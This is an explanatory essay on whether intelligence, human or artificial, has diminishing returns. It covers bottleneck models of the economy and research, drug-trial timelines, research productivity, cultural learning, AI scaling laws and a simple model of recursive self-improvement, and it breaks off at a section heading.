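In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks what would happen if intelligence became abundant. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. These returns can be low when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and he lists five things that would still limit them.

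The speed of the outside world limits what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. So does a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics rule out travelling faster than light and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

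Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, but not physical laws. Physicists could build a larger particle accelerator to get the missing data. Biologists could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and governments could make clinical trials less bureaucratic.

These workarounds depend on better thinking, not just faster thinking. A project that needs ten experiments in a row, each taking six months to run and another six to analyze, takes ten years. Faster thinking could at most make the analysis instant, which would cut the project to five years. If the researcher also chose experiments well enough to need only four, it would take two years. Inventing a technique that gave each answer in a month would cut that to four months.

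Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. He also expects self-improving AI to have less effect than many people imagine, because the same factors would limit the improved AI.

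Amodei argues that biology lacks ideas more than experiments, because a small number of researchers make many of the big discoveries, often on modest budgets, and many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that an idea was missing in that case. The same researchers' repeated successes are weaker evidence, because famous researchers also have better laboratories and more assistants. All of Amodei's examples also eventually worked, so they leave out problems that clever people still can't solve for lack of data.

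### A model with a physical and an intelligence sector

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu model this kind of limit mathematically. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which moves and changes things, and an intelligence sector, which decides how to do so. A skilled driver wastes less of an excavator's capacity than a careless one, but once none is wasted, digging faster requires a bigger excavator. Jobs that people must do in person, such as surgery and classroom teaching, count as physical even though they take a lot of thought.

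If *K* is the output of the physical sector and *I* is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

*Y* = [τ*K*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of the physical sector, and ρ reflects how easily one kind of output can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and total output has a ceiling if only one of them grows. This ceiling disappears when ρ is above zero, because the two are then substitutes.

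With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2*KI*/(*K* + *I*). If *K* stays at 1, increasing *I* from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82, but increasing it to 100 raises output only to 1.98. Output can't exceed 2*K*, which is 2 here. At *I* = 100, doubling intelligence would add 0.5% to output, while doubling *K* would add 98%.

The table compares this case with two others. In the second column of results, the sectors can partly replace each other (ρ = 0.25, a value Kording and Marinescu also try). In the last column they are complements again, but each tenfold increase in intelligence also doubles physical output, for instance through better factory design.

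| Intelligence *I* | Complements, *K* fixed at 1 | Substitutes, *K* fixed at 1 | Complements, *K* doubles with each tenfold rise in *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.72 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.8 | 7.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 (rounded) | 120 | 15.9 |

In all three cases, each extra unit of intelligence adds less than the one before, but only the first case has a fixed ceiling. The ceiling in the last column, 2*K*, keeps rising. It would stop rising if physical output reached a limit, such as a shortage of land or energy.

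Kording and Marinescu think the sectors are complements, so they expect the gains from AI to level off. Nobody has measured ρ directly for physical and intelligence output, so they take it to be about −0.67, based on how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing. This is a rough stand-in, since a factory worker supplies both muscle and judgement. They also note that the sectors would become easier to substitute for each other, raising ρ, if technology turned more physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a business trip.

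Even if they are right that a ceiling exists, it may be very high. In their main scenario τ is 0.2, so an economy starting with equal amounts of *K* and *I* could grow about elevenfold through intelligence alone. They also try a weight of 0.35, which limits output to about 5 times its starting level, and a weight of 0.1, which limits it to about 31 times. They chose these weights for illustration, so the model gives a reason to expect a ceiling but little idea of how high it is.

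Holding *K* fixed is more reasonable over a few years than over a century. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months, while the capital used in the American economy grew by only 2.9% in 2024. But if physical output grew by 2.9% a year, the ceiling would double every 24 years, or sooner if AI sped up that growth. They leave the effect of technological progress on physical production to future research.

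### Bottlenecks in research

Research may be the most important case, because it is how intelligence would find ways around the other limits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. He asks how much faster research would go, for the same budget, if AI became far better at some of those tasks.

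The answer depends on how the tasks combine. In Jones's main example, progress is the harmonic mean of what the tasks produce, an average that low values dominate. For two equally important tasks, this is the same formula as 2*KI*/(*K* + *I*), so perfecting one can at most double progress.

About two thirds of research spending goes on people and one third on equipment, materials and buildings. If everything in that third became unlimited and free, research would become 1.5 times as fast because a third of what held it back would be gone. Laboratories could also spend the savings on more researchers, which would speed it up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. In general, if the tasks that are still limited account for a fraction *f* of today's spending, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*f*².

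| Tasks that AI makes unlimited and free | Share of today's spending on all other tasks | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

However good AI was at its tasks, it would have to take over slightly more than half of those that people now do to achieve a tenfold speed-up. If it took over 80%, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

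The largest figure in the table is probably too high, because it holds only if AI also replaces microscopes, telescopes and laboratory buildings. If half of the spending on machine tasks goes to things AI cannot improve, the limit falls from 225 to about 18.

The limits also depend on the harmonic mean being the right average. Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it examined. The typical field was close to the harmonic mean, but the study compared teams with different people, not different machines. With somewhat weaker bottlenecks, which Jones also considers, the limit from perfecting all machine tasks rises from 2.25 to about 3.4, and the 225 rises to 3,375.

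Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not advance millions of times faster than before. This is persuasive evidence that perfecting one task is not enough to speed up a whole field as much. It is weaker evidence about AI that could take over most tasks at once, including deciding which calculations to do.

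Amodei and Jones therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Jones's model allows the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts if AI can do enough of the work. Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has laboratory robots or human assistants run them. Whether that removes the bottleneck depends on how much of the work is deciding what to do rather than carrying it out. In pure mathematics almost all of the work is thinking, so Jones's model allows enormous gains there, and AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures fit this. Jones expects smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are a larger share of the work.

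### Learning about the world

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models learned quickly because billions of people, over thousands of years, had already observed the world, tested their ideas and written down what they found. He argues that getting new knowledge of this kind takes "embodied" effort, meaning physical interaction with the world, guided by experience and a sense of what matters. An AI system that only reflects on its existing data can correct mistakes and notice patterns people missed, but it can't learn facts the data don't contain.

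*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, a January 2026 paper, argues that an agent could be intelligent without a body, because it could pursue goals in a purely digital environment where it would not need physical intuition. The paper concedes that AI will probably become intelligent through embodiment first, because a realistic simulated world is hard to build.

Heylighen is right that thought alone cannot supply missing facts about the world, but not every thinker needs a body to learn them. An astronomer learns about distant galaxies through a telescope, and an AI system could learn from the same images or choose where to point the telescope next. Heylighen accepts that robots and instruments can help collect data but thinks people must remain part of the process. His argument supports the need for instruments and experiments better than it supports the need for people.

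### Where better reasoning could speed up a new drug

Drug development combines most of these limits. To design a cancer drug, researchers first look for a mutation that drives the disease and work out what the affected protein does. They then search for a compound that blocks its effects without harming the patient too much, and test it in cells, animals and finally people.

Better reasoning helps most at the beginning of drug development. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts in moments the shapes of proteins that used to take long laboratory work to determine. Amodei sees it as proof that AI can solve important biological problems much better than people. Jones uses it as an example of a bottleneck, because a protein's shape is only part of what a drug designer needs to know. Researchers still have to find out how chemical changes to the protein alter its behaviour, and whether a promising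 compound works in a living body.

Testing is hard to speed up. According to Amodei, growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: three to understand the disease and find a compound, one for animal tests, and six for human trials. If AI did the first three years' work instantly, the drug would still take seven years.

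AI could save more time by finding a drug that works better. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, since it takes many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. Suppose half of patients survive for a year without the drug. A trial needs about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, an increase in survival to 55%. If the drug raises survival to 70%, about 90 per group are enough. A smaller trial can finish recruiting sooner, but researchers still have to wait a year to see who survives.

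A highly effective drug still needs safety tests. Researchers must give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Better models of the body might predict some side effects, but researchers would have to check those models against real patients before relying on them.

Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in only nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. But the virus was spreading so widely that researchers soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A drug against ageing would be much harder to test. Amodei acknowledges that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it yet. He suggests looking for measurable signs of ageing that respond sooner. Intelligence could help find such signs, but proving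 that they predict lifespan could take decades.

### Productivity in late 2026

If complementary inputs limit the value of intelligence, large improvements in AI should produce much smaller improvements in the economy. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls these inputs "weak links". He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He still thinks AI could well speed up economic growth, which has averaged about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years.

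Official productivity figures show no dramatic change so far. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth within the quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. We would expect slow growth in manufacturing if physical work were the bottleneck, but quarterly figures vary too much for a single quarter to show this.

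It is also hard to tell how much of the productivity growth comes from AI. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic and suggests that weak hiring may be holding it back. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (June 2026) begin their review by observing that the effect of generative AI on labour productivity "remains uncertain".

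Studies of particular tasks have found much larger effects from AI than broader studies have. Kording and Marinescu cite gains of 15 to 56% in some jobs, but time savings of only about 3% among Danish workers who used chatbots. In an American survey from late 2024, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time, which came to 1.4% across all workers. Kording and Marinescu see these modest averages as consistent with saturation. But the average across all workers is lower mostly because many of them were not using AI, and the tools have improved greatly since then.

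A new technology can have small effects because it has reached a ceiling or because people have not yet reorganized their work around it. Baily and colleagues distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from those that raise growth for much longer, such as inventions that make research more efficient. If AI belongs to the second group, much of its effect will appear only after research has led to new products and businesses have started using them.

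## Whether whole societies get less from more thinking

A society can do more thinking by employing more researchers, even if no one becomes more intelligent. The United States puts more than 20 times as much effort into research as it did in the 1930s, yet its productivity grows no faster. Many economists conclude that new ideas have become harder to find. If they are right, a civilization might also gain less and less from raising its intelligence, although making researchers more intelligent may not have the same effect as adding more of them.

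### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of effective researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once raised a crop's yield by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved. The number of effective researchers is total research spending divided by a typical researcher's wage, so an industry that spends $80 million when scientists earn $80,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money is spent on equipment.

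| Technology | Research effort | Progress | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Transistors per chip kept doubling every two years | Fell to 1/18 |
| Major American crops, 1969–2009 | Rose 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop | Yields kept growing by about 1.5% a year | Fell to between 1/6 and 1/24 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Rose 9-fold | Approvals per year nearly doubled | Fell to about 1/5 |

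For drugs, Bloom and colleagues used the number of approvals in the comparison instead of a growth rate. They also compared years of life saved from major diseases with the number of clinical trials and medical articles, and again found that the same effort brought smaller gains over time.

These declines depend on measuring progress in percentages. Clancy gives the example of American corn in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. The growth rate still fell from 1.5% to 1%, because yields started at about 100 bushels per acre and ended near 150.

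Chip researchers became less productive if progress is measured in percentage growth, but more productive if it is measured in transistors added. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, and the number added each year grows by the same factor. There were 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so each one added about 165,000 times as many transistors a year. Economists prefer percentages because living standards have grown by a fairly steady percentage, but this does not make percentages the right measure of how useful a discovery is.

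Some critics object that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, such as cars replacing horses. Returns could then fall within every technology while research as a whole stayed equally productive. Bloom and colleagues tried to account for this by using broader measures, including firms' sales and the productivity of the whole economy, and still found that research had become less productive. These measures include the effects of new kinds of technology, but many things besides research also affect them.

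### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years to examine separately how well research produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth. They found no general decline in patents per unit of research. Patents were still associated with about as much additional productivity growth as before, but the growth that patents did not explain fell.

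According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by about 50% after 1977, though the data are too noisy to confirm an increase. Breakthrough patents, defined as those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets, where productive firms now take customers from less productive ones more slowly than before.

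If this is right, part of the measured fall in research productivity has nothing to do with how hard ideas are to find. But patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can split one invention into several patents or patent things they would once have kept secret. The trend can also depend on whether patents are counted per inventor or per dollar. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter and colleagues studied three million patents and found that teams had grown since the mid-1970s and patents per inventor had dropped sharply, according to Utah State University. Patents per inventor can fall while patents per dollar rise if more people share the credit for each invention.

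### More researchers and better researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured the effect of a society adding researchers, not the effect of its researchers becoming more able. If ten people all miss a pattern, ten more people of similar ability will probably miss it too, but someone more able might notice it.

Adding researchers may even have lowered their average ability, meaning how productive they are at research, not how they score on a test. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the share of workers doing research tripled. They infer ability mainly from earnings. People who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the borderline between research and other work were less able than the average researcher.

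In the appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that American scientists and engineers born in the early 1980s scored lower on a military aptitude test than those born around 1960, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after controlling for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that lower ability may not fully explain the decline, because newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

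Even if the ability of chip researchers had halved, that would account for only a factor of two in the 18-fold decline, leaving a ninefold decline unexplained.

Ekerdt and Wu use a standard model to separate the two causes. If *A* is the level of technology and *Z* is the total amount of research (the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability), then

growth rate of *A* = *Z* × *A*^(φ − 1)

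The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If φ is 1, a constant amount of research produces constant percentage growth. If φ is 0, that research adds the same absolute amount each year, as with corn. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

In this model, each doubling of technology takes 2^(1 − φ) times as much research as the doubling before. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy corresponds to a φ of about −2, so each doubling would take eight times as much. Despite these steeply decreasing returns, a society that did the same amount of research every year would eventually pass any level of technology, though the wait could become enormous. Allowing for the fall in researchers' ability makes φ less negative, and Ekerdt and Wu calculate that this raises the predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85.

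The model also assumes that doubling everyone's ability has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, so it cannot show whether more capable researchers could make discoveries that simply having more researchers could not produce.

### Disruptive papers and patents

Researchers have also looked for diminishing returns in the scientific literature itself. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which depends on how later work cites a paper:

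CD = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. If *F* is 6, *B* is 4 and *R* is 10, the score is 0.1. The reasoning is that a disruptive paper makes older work irrelevant, so later authors stop citing the older work.

A paper with no references gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it within the chosen period. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 972,161 papers in the original analysis scored 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them off the graphs of the scores. In a similar database, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references, but when the team opened 100 of them, 93 had references missing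 from the database. Such gaps were more common in older records. Removing the papers that scored 1 almost eliminated the decline in disruptiveness for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that a decline remains when they apply the critics' statistical correction to the original data. The average score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that about 20% of the works they could classify in the critics' database were not research, including obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which usually have no references to record.

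*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, the critique's final title as listed by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious than the preprint's. Missing references probably did exaggerate the decline, but the reply is good evidence that they don't explain all of it. Longer reference lists could also lower the scores without any change in the quality of research. According to *The Economist*, a 2025 analysis by Alexander Petersen and colleagues allowed for this and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

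The average disruptiveness of papers can also fall without breakthroughs becoming rarer. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same over the decades, according to Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023). If a field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000 but still publishes only 100 highly disruptive ones, its average score will fall. The extra 90,000 papers would have added no highly disruptive work, but they might have been useful in other ways.

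### Tainter's theory of complexity

Tainter (1996) has a more general theory of why societies get less from solving problems. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, he argues that societies respond to problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, specialists and rules. Each addition takes resources, and over time the benefits shrink relative to the resources used. A society then needs ever more energy to keep going, and it collapses if it cannot get enough.

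Tainter's main example is the Roman Empire. In *Fragile, impermanent things*, an interview, he says Rome responded to growing threats in the third century by enlarging its government and army. Peasants had to support both from their harvests, and the empire had to spend more and more just to maintain what it already had. Emperors put less and less silver into their coins to pay the bills, and by about 270 the main silver coin contained only a few percent silver.

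The main objection is that other explanations fit Rome's history equally well. *Peak civilization* notes that people have proposed hundreds of causes for its fall, including invasions and epidemics. The eastern half of the empire also had a complex government and lasted until 1453.

Rising costs alone do not show diminishing returns. If Rome's enemies became twice as strong, the empire might need twice as many soldiers to stay as safe, even if each soldier was as useful as before. Tainter's theory also concerns complexity, which can increase without any gain in intelligence. Better thinking sometimes makes a solution simpler. When Europeans replaced Roman numerals with the digits 0 to 9, arithmetic became easier without requiring more clerks.

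### How larger populations accumulate skills

Research on cultural learning gives a reason to expect groups to gain more from intelligence than individuals do. People rarely have to invent the tools they use, because they can copy someone else's. One person's good idea can therefore help many others, including people not yet born.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how this depends on population size. Suppose that everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but by luck or insight a few are better. If α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β how much copies vary, average skill changes in each generation by

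−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves only if the population is large enough. When α is 7 times β, the threshold is about 616 people, and smaller populations gradually lose the skill. For a harder skill, with α at 8 times β, the threshold is about 1,674.

Doubling the population adds 0.69β to the change in each generation, so the returns to population size are logarithmic, but the gain recurs every generation and accumulates. Better learning that reduces α by 0.69β has the same effect. A small improvement in everyone's ability to learn could therefore matter a great deal to a society over time, even if each person noticed little benefit.

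Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Australians. They no longer made bone tools or caught fish. Henrich argued the population was too small to maintain difficult skills. Other researchers suggest the Tasmanians gave up fishing because they had better sources of food, so the case is not decisive.

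Comparisons between societies give mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of fishing tools that ten Pacific island societies used. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about 5.5 times as many tool types. However, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the environment predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size did.

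Experiments provide clearer evidence of cause and effect. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game and learn from each other's attempts. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. The result supports Henrich's mechanism, though a short game with at most 16 players can't show how large the effect is in a real society.

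### National test scores

The economist Garett Jones similarly argues in *Hive Mind* that your nation's average IQ matters much more than your own. In a 2010 study with Joel Schneider, he found that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay for an individual, while a national average one point higher goes with about 6% higher income per person.

Jones argues that people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and choose better policies, which also benefits their neighbours. Teamwork can add to the effect. Suppose ten people must each complete a step without error to make a product, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The product then works 35% of the time. If one person improves to 95%, output rises by 5.6%. If all ten improve, it rises by 72%, more than ten times as much.

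The cooperation argument has some experimental support. Eugenio Proto and colleagues sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or cheat. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. This is better evidence for one of Jones's mechanisms than for the size of the effect on a country's income.

The national IQ figures have serious flaws. Most come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn and his colleagues. In their 2002 collection, 104 of the 185 countries had no test data, so they estimated those scores from other countries' results. Many of the remaining samples were small or unrepresentative. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the tests from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average of about 80, compared with Lynn's figure of below 70. Even scores from the better samples may not be comparable,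 because people with little schooling or no experience of such tests are at a disadvantage. Poverty can also lower scores through malnutrition and disease, so the correlation between scores and income does not show which causes the other.

School tests give a better comparison. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries' scores on international mathematics and science tests with their economic growth between 1960 and 2000. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, after allowing for initial income and years of schooling. After 40 years, a country that grew 4% a year would be about 2.2 times as rich as if it had grown 2% a year. By comparison, a study of 22 countries by Hanushek and colleagues found that workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy than others in the same country earned about 18% more.

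Hanushek and Woessmann also compared the earnings of immigrants in the United States. Immigrants educated in countries with higher test scores earned more, but the home country's scores made no such difference for immigrants from the same countries who were educated in the United States. This supports the idea that schooling produces skills employers value, and that high scores are not merely a byproduct of a country's success.

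The estimate for growth is less secure, because students took many of the tests near the end of the period or after it. In 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship. Good government could also explain part of the link, by improving both schools and economies. The evidence makes it plausible that a society gains more from its members' skills than they do individually, but the ratio may be much smaller than Jones's six to one. The evidence also concerns skills that schools can teach, and raising intelligence by other means might have different effects.

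Hanushek and Woessmann found that advanced skills, as well as basic ones, were associated with economic growth. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of students with basic skills went with 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the same rise in the share of top performers went with 1.3 percentage points. The second rise is much harder to achieve, though, because far fewer students reach the higher level.

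### Mathematical problems that had stalled

Research may slow down because few good ideas remain or because researchers lack the ability or time to find them. Statistics on research productivity can't distinguish these explanations, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 help, because they show what a different kind of thinker could find where people had made little progress.

Matrix multiplication is the clearest case. Judged by results per researcher, the field would have looked almost exhausted before OpenAI's breakthrough in October. Yet a large improvement was still possible, so the field had lacked the kind or amount of thinking needed to find it.

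It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm through better thinking or just more of it. The 14 million tokens it wrote in the process come to roughly 10 million words, which would take a mathematician writing 2,000 words a day about 14 years. But experts had collectively spent far longer than that on the problem, so the amount of work alone is unlikely to explain the result.

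Researchers may also have failed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis earlier because many of them believed it, and so had little reason to look for an algorithm that would prove it wrong. Soon after AI refuted it, Mazor and Pass found an elementary proof with help from ChatGPT, which suggests that the missing ideas were within human understanding.

These successes do not show that AI can revive every stalled field. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems it tried. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because it needs no experiments and a computer can check a proof. A plant breeder with equally good ideas would still have to wait for the next harvest to find out which ones worked.

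## The cost of raising machine intelligence

Many limits on animal brains don't apply to machines. A computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, share energy with a gut or put off growing while it learns. Each person also has to learn almost everything from scratch, which takes about 20 years, while engineers can copy a trained AI model onto new chips in minutes.

Machine intelligence requires chips, electricity, data and designers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, as much as 28 human brains by Herculano-Houzel's figure. Training a model takes far more energy than running it once. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations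 to train. On H100s working at 40% of their top speed, 10^26 operations would use about 50 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what 11,000 human brains use in 20 years.

However, a company has to train a model only once, and all its users benefit. If another $1 billion of training makes a model worth $20 more to each of 100 million people, the improvement is worth $2 billion, twice its cost. An animal with a larger brain has to feed that brain by itself. It can therefore make sense to put far more resources into improving one model than natural selection could have favored putting into one animal's brain.

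### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their loss measures how badly they predict, and it falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to what actually comes next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss *L* falls as a small power of the computing *C* used for training, provided the model and its training data grow in the right proportions:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

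Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. If the first step raises the price of training from $1 million to $10 million, the second raises it to $100 million and the third to $1 billion. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing (2^20).

In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted a similar formula in which the loss cannot fall below 1.69, however large the model. This floor represents the unavoidable error in predicting what someone will write next. By the team's figures, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much computing.

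Models can keep becoming more useful even as their loss flattens. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Capability scores have their own problem, which *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out. Each degree on a thermometer stands for the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

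### Better training methods

Scaling laws describe how much a given method improves with more computing, but better methods can also achieve the same result with less. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of many tests into a single scale of capability and used it to estimate that methods become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13,000 to train in five years. A company that never increased its computing would gain the equivalent of a tenfold increase about every 15 months.

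Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe, has also been improving faster. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The faster decline has lasted less than a year and was measured on only one kind of text, but if improvement were running out, we would expect the loss to fall more slowly.

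Some of the gain from better methods may depend on having more computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations and left out reinforcement learning, which may explain much of the gap between this figure and Ho and colleagues' sixfold.

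### When machines improve themselves

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Whether this would happen depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next one. A simple equation for the growth of a machine's intelligence *I* over time *t* is

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*r*

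The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and *r* describes how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 0, intelligence makes no difference to the speed. If *r* is 1, doubling intelligence doubles the speed, and if *r* is 2, doubling intelligence quadruples the speed.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by *I*^*r* and integrate. Starting from *I* = 1, this gives *I* = e^(*ct*) when *r* is 1, and otherwise

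*I* = [1 + (1 − *r*)*ct*]^(1/(1 − *r*))

When *r* is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and intelligence rises without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. When *r* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*c*), and *I* becomes infinite. No real machine could have infinite intelligence, so something the equation leaves out would have to slow the growth before then. The table uses a *c* of 0.1 per year.

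| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | Infinite |

After five years the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest, so we could hardly tell an explosion from a slowdown using early measurements. An explosion would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite after 20 years, so does its logarithm.

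#### Three views of the feedback

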